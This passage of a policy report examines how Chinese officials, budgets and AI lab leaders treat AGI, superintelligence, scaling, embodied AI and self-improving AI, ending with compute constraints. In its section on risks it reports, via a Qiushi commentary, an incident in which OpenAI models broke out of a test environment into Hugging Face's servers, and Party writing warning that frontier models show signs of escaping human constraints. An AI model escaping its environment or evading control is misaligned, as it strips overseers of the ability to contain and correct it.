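Infrastructure and defence get far more money than any other field. AI comes next, but only because the table includes company spending and a state plan that Beijing has not confirmed. Without those two rows, AI would rank far below space and close to fusion. The state also pays for AI research, probably several tens of billions of yuan a year, but even then the figure would have to be well over 100 billion yuan to move AI above space. The chip row probably understates total state support because it leaves out tax breaks, local funds and the reported plan for up to 500 billion yuan of subsidies.

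Several rows overlap, so adding them up would give a misleading total. The infrastructure row includes computing networks, which probably cover the state data centres and some of the companies' investment. The AI fund contains money from the Big Fund, and the defence budget may pay for some military space work.

Fusion, space and defence are the easiest to compare because all three are mainly government spending, although much of the fusion money is capital in state companies. The fund rows are harder to compare because the state receives shares and may recover its money. Company capital expenditure is the least comparable. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can cut it within months if chips become unavailable or investors lose patience, whereas a government may keep paying for a Moon landing or a warship that will never earn a profit.

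## What official documents say about AGI and superintelligence

Official texts are more direct evidence of what Chinese leaders want than budgets, which show what the state buys but seldom why. These texts mention AGI more often than one would expect if the government were interested only in practical applications, but they do so briefly, and the Chinese term is ambiguous. Official texts discuss superintelligence mainly as a danger, and those that do commit the government to very little.

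### How much authority each text has

Xi Jinping's statements have the most authority, because he leads the Party and officials have to show that they follow him. In an article on global AI governance in the Party journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), Qing Yuan (2026) calls Xi's remarks on the subject a "guide to action". Most speeches are too general to act on directly, so ministries and provinces have to turn them into policy.

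| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi | The Party's leader | Sets the line for other officials, usually without details |
| Politburo readout | The Politburo, through state media | Summarises a meeting in carefully chosen phrases |
| State Council plan | The cabinet | Gives ministries and provinces tasks, often with dates |
| Ministry framework | A ministry or regulator | Covers one field, as binding rules or as technical advice |
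| Party journal article | Authors and editors working for the Party | Explains policy or airs an idea, but gives no orders |

The five-year plan has both political and administrative authority, since the Central Committee recommends its contents and the legislature approves it. Politburo readouts vary more in authority. Some report decisions, while others report a "collective study session", where experts lecture the members and Xi then comments. A study session shows what Xi wants other leaders to think about, but it doesn't allocate money or set deadlines.

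*Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee, so its editors are unlikely to print an idea that the leadership considers unacceptable. But articles by anyone other than Xi have much less authority than his speeches, which the journal also publishes, and commentaries that appear only on its website have even less. Articles in the journal or on its website can be bolder than a five-year plan, because no ministry has to act on them.

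### One term with two meanings

The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". Qing Yuan describes AI as a whole as a *tongyong* disruptive technology, which plainly refers to its many uses rather than to human-level intelligence.

The industry ministry used the word in a similar way in June 2025, when it told its units to coordinate *tongyong* large models with industry-specific ones. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Johnson (2025) takes this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy. More likely, the ministry was distinguishing models like the one behind ChatGPT from models built for a particular industry.

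The term sometimes clearly means AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, is tasked with building agents that have humans' core cognitive abilities.

At other times, "general artificial intelligence" clearly doesn't mean human-level AI. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that drew more than 120 companies. Days later, more than 300 teams took part in a national competition in Anhui with almost the same name. Nobody had built human-level AI, so the entrants could hardly have been applying it.

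*Tongyong* AI can mean either "general-purpose AI" or AGI. A translator has to choose one, so an English version can look more definite than the original. The surrounding words are usually the best guide. Officials probably mean "general-purpose" if they contrast *tongyong* AI with specialised models, and AGI if they treat it as something researchers have yet to reach.

The term for superintelligence, *chaoji rengong zhineng*, is less ambiguous. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue on the subject, *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*. Peng Fei, the paper's commentator, opened by contrasting superintelligence with AGI, which he said people discuss with enthusiasm. At least some official writers therefore distinguish between the two.

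### From the 2017 plan to the AI+ initiative

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's research topics include, in Johnson's translation, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Chinese phrase could also mean general-purpose mathematical models and theory for AI, because *tongyong* ("general") can describe either the AI or the models.

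Johnson also cites the plan's goal of AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on data that a system did not see in training. Even a spam filter needs this ability, so the goal is weak evidence of an interest in AGI. Johnson is also inconsistent about the plan's wording, because he quotes the Chinese term for AGI from it but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

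In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He called AI "a key strategic lever" in global competition and urged scientists to explore its "uncharted zones". Johnson thinks this appeal presupposed an ambition to build AGI, even though Xi did not use the term. But Xi could have made the same appeal if he only wanted better factories, weapons and research.

The Politburo did use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The readout of its meeting on the economy included an instruction to attach importance to developing it, foster an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Few texts on the subject have more authority, but Johnson leaves it out of his history.

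The Politburo may have meant human-level AI, or it may have meant ChatGPT and similar general-purpose models, which were widely discussed at the time. The readout covered the subject in one sentence and did not define the term, so it is hard to tell which meaning was intended.

Local governments were more specific. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong* AI, which included pooling computing power, opening up training data and funding research on large models. The measures also included "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied AI and systems modelled on the brain. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a similar notice that divided the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. These documents are good evidence that some officials wanted to support AGI research, but weaker evidence of the national leadership's views,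 since cities also adopt fashionable terms to compete for companies and funding.

The Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its reasoning model. Xi told the members to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He wanted progress in basic theory, along with hardware and software that China could control. Johnson calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, but none of the remarks he quotes mention it. Xinhua's headline emphasised self-reliance and applications, which suggests that state media, at least, considered those the main points.

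The State Council issued its AI+ initiative in August 2025. It sets adoption targets for devices, agents and applications of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and also covers AI models for science, "AI-native enterprises" and AI agents in public administration. The goal for 2035 is for AI to be used throughout China's economy and society.

Johnson argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The targets make this unlikely. If "applications" meant applications of AGI, China would have to invent AGI and spread it through most of the economy within about two years. The targets make much more sense for phones, software agents and factory systems that already exist. The parts on scientific research are closer to frontier AI, since models that help scientists make discoveries might also speed up AI research. But the aim Johnson quotes is a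 new way of doing science.

### The passage in the 15th five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, contains the clearest national statement so far. Its section on models and algorithms promises support for AI agents, embodied intelligence and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's translation). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the same idea AGI and describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention it.

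That claim is defensible but depends on how one classifies earlier texts. The Politburo's April 2023 readout uses the term, but it is a meeting summary rather than a policy document. The phrase in the 2017 plan, which is a policy document, may refer to general-purpose models.

The phrase in the 15th plan probably means AGI. The next sentence covers "general-purpose large language models" and models for particular industries separately. China already has general-purpose language models, so the drafters would have had little reason to promise to look for a path to them. The wording also resembles the phrase in Beijing's 2023 measures, which suggests that an aim the capital adopted three years earlier is now in the national plan.

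The plan also lists building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its frontier science projects. This is a more concrete task than exploring pathways, but it involves a different approach from today's large language models.

Still, AGI is a small part of the plan. Neither passage has a date, a budget or a measure of success. The wording is also cautious. The plan promises to "accelerate breakthroughs" in AI theory and core technologies and to "fully implement" the AI+ initiative, but only to explore pathways to general AI.

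AI+, by contrast, has a chapter and a box listing applications in six areas: science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. Examples include forecasting power stations' output, breeding crops, tutoring children and inspecting workplaces. The chapter's stated aim is to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

### How officials describe the risks

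The plan's chapter on regulation is mainly about familiar harms from AI. The government promises to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, and to develop a system for monitoring risks, giving early warnings and responding to emergencies. The chapter contains nothing specific about AI escaping human control.

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework includes loss of human control among the risks it covers. Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published it in September 2025, under the guidance of the internet regulator, as advice to developers and users rather than law. The framework shows that specialists within the system took the danger seriously before it appeared prominently in the Party's own journals.

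Xi addressed the subject in July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His four proposals were to keep AI development open, ensure that AI is safe and controllable, encourage exchange between civilisations, and improve global governance. He also asked how humans should live with machines once machines begin to think, according to a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on *Qiushi*'s website.

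Zhong's commentary and Qing Yuan's later article contain the same long sentence about keeping AI "always under human control". Both were written to explain Xi's speech, so the sentence probably comes from it. If so, Xi has endorsed the principle himself. The principle applies to any powerful AI system, so endorsing it doesn't show that he expects superintelligence.

Zhong was writing about an attack that month in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers. He called it the arrival of something people had long feared. To explain how a system could do harm without malice, he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips because making them is its only goal. He also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of complete loss of control, and the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly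 Meta's chief AI scientist.

His conclusion was far less radical than these examples. He wanted governments to speed up regulation, companies to build in safeguards, and developers to limit what AI agents may decide. He opposed refusing to develop AI. He also blamed America's market-led approach for the incident, so the commentary was both a warning and an argument for China's model of governance.

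Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a September 2026 essay that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power and China's political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026). American AI executives had warned the previous week that AI could destroy humanity, which Beijing dismissed as "fearmongering". The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) concluded that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart.

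Chen's ministry exists to protect the political system, so he would probably stress political threats whatever he thought about superintelligence. He could also give this warning without believing in AGI, because existing AI systems can already produce propaganda and help people organise. But he is a serving minister, so his essay is better evidence of the government's immediate concerns than a commentary on a journal's website is.

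### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article by Qing Yuan that lists the main obstacles to governing AI across borders. Most of the dangers it mentions are familiar: forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict.

Qing Yuan describes a further, "more alarming" danger: frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during a *zhineng baofa* AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect. He writes that this could even create major risks to human survival. Elsewhere he writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", and that their abilities are hard to predict with traditional assessments.

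Readers disagree about whether to translate *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion", the technical term for a runaway process in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst". *Baofa* describes an eruption or sudden outbreak, and Chinese writers more often translate the technical term with *baozha*, the ordinary word for an explosion. Qing Yuan may therefore have meant only the current surge in AI.

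The remark about self-evolution makes the stronger reading plausible, but on either translation, the Party's leading journal has published a warning to officials that AI could acquire its own goals and endanger humanity. If Qing Yuan meant the current surge, he may have been describing a nearer danger, since no runaway process would have to begin first.

The larger dispute is about how much weight the article carries. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs notes that others may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Both views can be right, because Sheehan is comparing the article with what such outlets had printed before, while the second view concerns what the government will do next.

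The article's proposals support the more cautious view. Qing Yuan wants red lines that no developer may cross, better technology for detecting risks, and human control of AI at all times. He also wants to leave industry "reasonable" room to experiment and objects to American export controls. He suggests that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. He doesn't propose slowing the development of frontier models, although that would be an obvious response to a threat to human survival.

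Others close to the government openly oppose a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is the main thing" and that limits should apply only to systems able to exceed their design or change their own goals, according to the Russian news site Sia.ru. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, in the Party-owned Global Times, mocked a New York Times essay that had predicted a Chinese panic over AI. The article called Chinese debate "clear-eyed" and criticised Americans for discussing whether to slow AI "arbitrarily".

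On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published a shortened version of the article that kept the sentence warning about human survival. The shorter version covers the dangers and links to the proposals. Keeping the sentence is modest evidence that the wording was deliberate, since the editors had eleven days to remove it if a senior official had objected.

### The Trump–Xi meeting

Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* article appeared. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's account is brief and adds little, according to jacquesthibs.

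The *Qiushi* article elaborated on a speech that Xi had given in July, and its main subject was global governance in general. That is a simpler explanation for the article than a connection with the meeting, though the dates fit both and a warning in a Party journal could have prepared officials for an agreement with America.

The American accounts are also weak evidence that Xi fears superintelligence. Keeping humans involved in military decisions guards against accidents with existing systems, such as a false alarm that leads to a missile launch. The two governments have not published the terms of the "joint guardrails", so it is unclear what they cover.

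### Two readings of the same texts

Johnson argues that AGI has moved from a distant possibility to an explicit goal of Chinese policy. He says the Party is pursuing both breakthroughs in general models and the use of AI throughout the economy, and that wider use produces revenue and public support, which help fund frontier research. He therefore thinks analysts are wrong to treat the emphasis on applications as evidence that China isn't interested in AGI.

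RAND and MERICS read the texts as mainly about industrial use and self-reliance. The AI+ targets support this reading, as do Xi's 2025 call for hardware and software that China can control and the plan's aim of leading in industrial applications. The reading also fits Beijing's economic goals as RAND describes them, since most of the value is meant to come from outside the AI industry.

The disagreement depends partly on what "frontier" means in Party texts. Johnson argues that since 2017 the Party has used "new-generation AI" to include general intelligence. This reading lets him count later calls for frontier breakthroughs as calls for AGI, even when the speaker doesn't use the term. But his argument depends heavily on the disputed phrase in the 2017 plan. Without that phrase, Xi's speeches of 2018 and 2025 show only that he wanted China to lead in AI.

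Johnson's case is stronger when it relies on texts that use the term "AGI". The Beijing institute's mission and the city's 2023 measures both support his case. The 15th plan, which appeared five months after his article, also supports it by giving AGI the place in national planning that he had claimed for it. After that, it is hard to argue that the Chinese government is interested only in applications.

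His claim that AGI is *central* goes too far, however. The State Council set numerical targets and dates for AI adoption, and ministries and provinces know that Beijing can check their progress. No comparable target exists for AGI. Even if nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough, planners could have set intermediate goals, such as the size of a computing cluster or a model's performance on a test, but they set neither.

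Johnson is right that adoption and AGI research can support each other. That also means the many passages on adoption fit both readings, so they can't show that AGI is the real purpose. The texts as a whole are consistent with a government that sees AGI as a worthwhile research goal, wants Chinese scientists to pursue it, and expects most of the benefits this decade to come from using AI that falls short of AGI.

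### Whether any text endorses scaling

None of these texts presents ever larger models and more computing power as the route to AGI. The 15th plan comes closest, with a promise to conduct feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Developers would need such clusters to train the largest models, so officials who believed in scaling would want them. But the promise appears in a section on infrastructure, apart from the passage on general AI, and does not commit the government to building the clusters.

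Elsewhere in that section the language is restrained. The government wants "orderly" development of computing, with some regions "moderately expanding" capacity for users who need fast responses. It also wants cheaper computing for small companies. The section on algorithms includes research into more efficient ways to train and run models. Greater efficiency would appeal both to believers in scaling, because it makes each chip more useful, and to people who only want to spend less.

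Officials seem to be spreading their support across several approaches, as they do in fusion. Beijing's measures mention embodied and brain-inspired systems, Shanghai's notice lists five kinds of intelligence, and the national plan has its brain-inspired project. The plural "pathways" in the English translation isn't reliable evidence of this, because Chinese nouns don't normally show whether they are singular or plural.

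In June 2026 the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* published essays on AI by three invited experts. One of them, Yang Jianlei, urged China to abandon the Western "brute-force" approach of piling up computing and electricity. He described AI as a tool that extends human abilities and has no consciousness or independent judgement, and he dismissed fears of machines replacing people as a misunderstanding. The editors offered the essays "for readers' reference", so his view is not official policy.

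Yang calls computing one of the three basic elements of AI, along with algorithms and data, and lists electricity supply among China's main advantages. He also admits that China lacks secure access to advanced training chips. He says foreign restrictions and heavy domestic demand push China towards a different approach. His preference for efficiency may therefore come as much from the chip shortage as from doubts about what larger models can do.

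## What Chinese laboratories and scientists say about AGI and scaling

Some leaders of Chinese AI companies endorse scaling far more openly than any official text does. Other prominent scientists think general intelligence will require a body and experience of the physical world. Others would rather China put existing AI to use than pursue AGI. Several people hold more than one of these views.

### The case for larger models

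In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met online for four hours with investors in the company's first outside funding round. A purported transcript began circulating in July. In the extracts translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says, "I currently see no ceiling to the scaling of language models."

Liang doesn't think larger models are enough, though. Today's models stop learning when their training ends, so developers have to prepare new data and train them again. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He wants models that learn continually as they work, and he expects general intelligence to follow easily once someone solves that problem. Nobody has yet found a method that works. He thinks the search needs ideas and very few chips, so DeepSeek's spending on compute would understate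 his confidence in AGI.

Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it published *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). That article reported that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. The transcript is the only source for his remark about scaling, but his commitment to AGI has separate support. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, published in the South China Morning Post a month before the leak, cited a source who said Liang had repeatedly stressed that goal at the meeting.

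In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), told the company's annual conference in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared inevitable and would lead to superintelligence. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a Substack essay that includes a translation of the speech, calls it the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

Wu described three stages. AI first learns from human writing, then acts for people by using tools and writing code, and finally improves itself until it surpasses humans. The last stage depends on two breakthroughs, giving AI direct access to raw data from the physical world and enabling it to retrain and redesign itself. For example, he said carmakers now plan next year's model from surveys and meetings, but a superintelligence with all the data on how people use their cars could design a far better one.

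Wu's company sells cloud computing, so it benefits if customers expect AI to need enormous amounts of compute. Alibaba Cloud planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). Wu also uses his terms loosely. Six weeks after the speech, he called AGI "a present reality", according to zhangxinyue's *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (2025), though he can hardly have meant human-level AI.

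Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, is more doubtful that scaling is worth the cost. He spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Zhipu organised with Tsinghua University. As translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said Zhipu will probably keep scaling because it still raises the upper limit of intelligence, but he called it "the dumbest way" to make progress. He said a developer could increase its training data from 30 terabytes to 100, spend one or two billion, and gain very little. Tang wants developers to measure how much intelligence they gain per unit of investment, and to look for new methods that improve the ratio.

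Tang's view is compatible with Liang's, since scaling can have no ceiling and still become more expensive at every step. Nor has Zhipu stopped paying for it. To explain the performance of its later model GLM-5.3, the company cited more training environments, more varied tasks and more compute, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. (A training environment is a setting, such as a software project, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.)

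Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, concentrates on getting more from the same data. He told the summit that a new training method had doubled his company's "token efficiency", meaning that a model learns as much from half the text. Moonshot used the method to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, so it used efficiency to support scaling rather than replace it. To explain why he would not stop, Yang quoted a conversation with his company's own model, Kimi, to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

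Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's principal AI researcher, saw no sign that progress in AI for businesses was slowing. He said developers could continue to make models larger and train them on real tasks without much radical innovation. None of these people thinks scaling has stopped working, but they disagree about how much it costs and what else AGI requires.

### Why some scientists want AI to have a body

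Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay for ChinaTalk, collects the views of Chinese scientists who think language models cannot reach AGI by themselves. Their arguments differ in detail but combine into one line of reasoning:

1. Text contains only what people have already expressed. A model trained on it is limited by what people noticed and wrote down.
2. Images, sound and other sensor data contain much that nobody has put into words, so a general system should learn from them too.
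3. To act sensibly, the system needs a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will change if it does something. A language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts the next state of the world.
4. Such predictions can be wrong, and any simulation is simpler than reality. A robot that pushes a cup finds out what the cup really does.
5. The system corrects its model with the result and acts again. This loop can continue without people producing more text.

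Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects AI to progress from language models that interact with people, to agents that interact with virtual worlds, to robots that interact with the physical world. He thinks most AI research has wrongly separated thinking from the body. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, considers embodied AI crucial to understanding the physical world, but he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhu Song-chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also wants AI to learn emotions and values from human examples.

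Some developers in Wuhan extend this view beyond robots. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes their hope that data from all kinds of human activity will help produce AGI. Each use of AI in a hospital or factory would yield data that improves the system and makes it more useful. On this theory, spreading AI through a city's economy is a form of AGI research.

The embodied argument is weakest where it goes from saying that physical data would help to saying that a body is necessary. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check many answers automatically, so a model can learn from its mistakes without a robot. Zhipu trained its models this way after users complained that an earlier one couldn't write a working computer game. Software can also attempt thousands of tasks at once, while a robot has to wait for physical events to happen.

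Liang expects the reverse order, in which AI first learns to improve itself and then solves robotics. He regards world models as "irrelevant" to higher levels of intelligence, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes. He still thinks DeepSeek will end up working on embodied AI, because people need help with housework and travel as well as with computers.

At the January summit, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a better argument that AI needs physical feedback. He said that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has not transformed drug development, because scientists still have to run slow experiments. He wants AI to direct laboratory robots. His example shows that AI needs access to the physical world to speed up some kinds of science, but it doesn't show that AI needs a body to think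 as well as a person.

### Applications before AGI

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argues that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China should use AI to solve practical development problems, and he associates AGI with American interest in philosophical questions about human existence. Qian thinks the government's support for robots is similarly practical, because China has a low birth rate and its workforce will shrink.

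Both men's arguments could hold even if AGI is possible. A country with too few workers has good reason to want better robots this decade, whatever it expects from AI in the next. Zhang Yaqin's institute at Tsinghua, for example, specialises in AI for industry, but he has also given a speech on AGI and laid out a path to it. He expects embodied AI to come after today's models, and then a biological stage.

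### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also applies the term to systems that revise their own answers, adjust the software around them, or train on data they have generated. Only systems that carry out AI research could plausibly replace the people who now develop AI.

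Liang told investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help DeepSeek build the one after it. He called this the fastest route to AGI. He said the models could not yet do the work alone but were already very useful alongside people. He does not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, though progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a system that acts, receives a signal about the result, and then modifies its own model. This is the embodied loop, and the model would also be training itself. Tang told the summit that he wanted machines to criticise their own work continually and learn what to do better. Zhipu's existing products are a modest step in that direction. Its GLM-5.1 model can revise its approach to a programming task over hundreds of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can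 rethink its own coding strategy*, but this doesn't change the model itself.

Yao thinks self-learning has already begun and will grow gradually. His examples were American. Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, he said, and the programming company Cursor retrained its models every few hours on user data. These systems improve only in narrow settings, so they don't yet seem very powerful. Yao also pointed out that people haven't agreed on what would prove a larger breakthrough. The proof might be a trading system that makes a great deal of money, or a solution to a scientific problem that people had failed to solve.

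Two Chinese organisations have made more specific claims. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that it fed records of the system's work back into training. Neither self-reported figure shows how much faster research has become, because a company can generate most of its code automatically and still wait months for good ideas, and a hundred new designs may include none worth using.

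Qian notes that neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai institute described its research in terms of AI agents and the government's AI+ adoption targets. She concludes that foreign analysts who search for American terms will miss relevant work, and such a search would indeed miss these two cases. But she also writes that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use those terms, which is no longer true of all of them. In August 2026 the Beijing company ModelBest issued an English press release titled *China's AI Company is heading for RSI* (PR Newswire, 2026), using the abbreviation for recursive self-improvement.

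### Does each country imagine the AGI it can build?

Qian suggests that each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has. America has plenty of chips and strong software companies, so its laboratories expect AI to reach AGI by writing code and doing AI research. China has factories and robots but too few advanced chips, so its scientists prefer a theory in which physical experience matters more than compute. The slower timetable also gives China's chip industry time to improve.

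Wu and Ren fit the theory well. Wu sells computing and predicts a superintelligence that needs vast amounts of it, while Ren runs a manufacturer and wants AI for practical work. Even Liang's interest in continual learning suits a company short of chips, since he says the research needs hardly any chips.

The chip shortage can't have created Zhang Bo's and Zhu's ideas, though it may have brought them more supporters and money. Zhang was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, and Zhu's institute opened in 2020, two years before America restricted sales of its best AI chips to China.

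The theory also does not easily explain the differences between companies within each country. Google DeepMind and the American start-up World Labs are building world models despite having better access to chips. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are investing heavily in AI that writes code, even though chips are still scarce in China. If resources determined beliefs, the companies with the least compute should be the most eager to abandon the American approach.

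Qian acknowledges that China has no single agreed path, and makes the weaker but more convincing claim that shortages, government priorities and sincere beliefs probably developed together. Her essay quotes prominent people but doesn't count how many researchers hold each view, so it can't show that the embodied approach dominates. China's resources probably explain the public funding for this approach better than they explain any one laboratory's beliefs.

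### How far to trust public statements

Most of these statements had investors in their audience. Liang was speaking to investors, and Zhang Peng described his loop in an interview shortly before Zhipu's stock-market listing. In KrASIA's *Qiming's Alex Zhou on staying half a step ahead*, Zhou says that his venture capital firm divides AI into about 15 or 16 fields and that investors agree on the appeal of only two, models and embodied AI. Founders therefore have a financial reason to promise AGI through large models, robots or both. The promise also helps with recruitment, since ambitious researchers may prefer working on AGI to improving a shopping app.

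Liang's claims are more credible because he invested about 20 billion yuan in the round himself, nearly half the total. He also says that DeepSeek neglected its consumer products and considered closing them, and that its researchers choose their own projects for at least half their working time. A company that only wanted to sell chatbots would probably not do this. But Liang also benefited personally, since his investment kept him in control and the round more than doubled his net worth to $36 billion.

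Unflattering statements about Chinese AI deserve more trust because they do little to attract customers, although they could support a request for more chips or government help. Tang said that China's gap with America might be widening, because American companies keep their best models closed. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years at 20%, and called even that very optimistic. Yao was more hopeful, but said Chinese researchers still preferred safe problems to unproven ones such as continual learning.

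Fear of the government can also make company leaders say less than they believe. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* traces this caution to 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation and the planned listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant collapsed. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed in 2021. Many founders then avoided grand predictions until, according to the essay, DeepSeek's success changed the mood. Their silence about AGI in those years is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. The essay also describes a "faith gap", in which people in Chinese technology constantly talk about AGI without believing in it, so a mention of AGI in a company's publicity is weak evidence of belief.

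### What reaches the leadership

Scientists and company founders have had access to China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, which Xi chaired. Zheng thinks that, besides processing data, AGI must sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens. Three months after the briefing, he told an AI conference that systems should break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to refine their behaviour, which is close to the embodied loop he describes for AGI.

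Officials asked Liang for his opinions on government policy at a symposium in January 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. The next month he attended another, which Xi chaired. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) noted that state media's account of that meeting did not quote him. His attendance shows that China's leaders valued DeepSeek, but not that they shared his view of scaling.

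Qian finds traces of the scientists' ideas in the 15th five-year plan. The passage on exploring paths to AGI also promotes embodied AI and "swarm intelligence", in which many agents work together. Zhang Yaqin had linked groups of agents to AGI in his 2025 speech. The plan also supports developing general-purpose and industry-specific models side by side, which resembles a path to AGI that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed in 2024.

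Similar wording doesn't prove that these speeches influenced the plan. Beijing's city government had already named embodied AI as a path to AGI in May 2023, before either speech. The idea may have reached the plan through the city, which backs Zhu's institute, or through the many experts whom planners consult. Zheng's briefing is the most direct link between an advocate of the embodied view and the people who approve national policy, but Xi's published remarks from that session stressed self-reliance and applications.

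The government also influences the laboratories. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that creatively interpret the AI+ initiative to justify research on AGI, and academics who promise that human-level AI will help manufacturing or public administration. Liang reportedly told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent", but the state's AI investment fund helped back the same funding round.

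## How access to compute limits Chinese AI

Chinese laboratories have fewer and weaker AI chips than their American rivals, largely because of American export controls. This shortage could keep China's spending on data centres low even if its leaders fully accepted the scaling view. The best Chinese models trail America's by only about half a year, although by most estimates America has between five and sixteen times as much compute.

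### What compute buys

The largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips, often for months. Before such a run, researchers need compute for smaller experiments that test which designs and data work best. Reasoning models use more compute to answer a question, because they work through it in many steps. Serving customers also takes compute, in proportion to how many people use a model and how much it writes for them.

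These uses compete for the same chips. A company with many customers may have to delay experiments to keep its service running, though the customers' money helps it buy more chips later. Chinese companies have less of this money. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the American research organisation Epoch AI.

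### Number, performance and utilisation

The compute that a country can actually use is the product of three numbers:

usable compute = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical maximum that a chip achieves in practice. China is short on all three, and the shortages multiply.

Epoch AI estimated the first two for 2026 by comparing Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. It measures their performance in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) with the same rated processing power. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 per chip, and Nvidia's to 23 million, or 3.9 per chip. Nvidia would therefore make almost four times as many chips, each more than six times as powerful on average, for about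 26 times as much compute.

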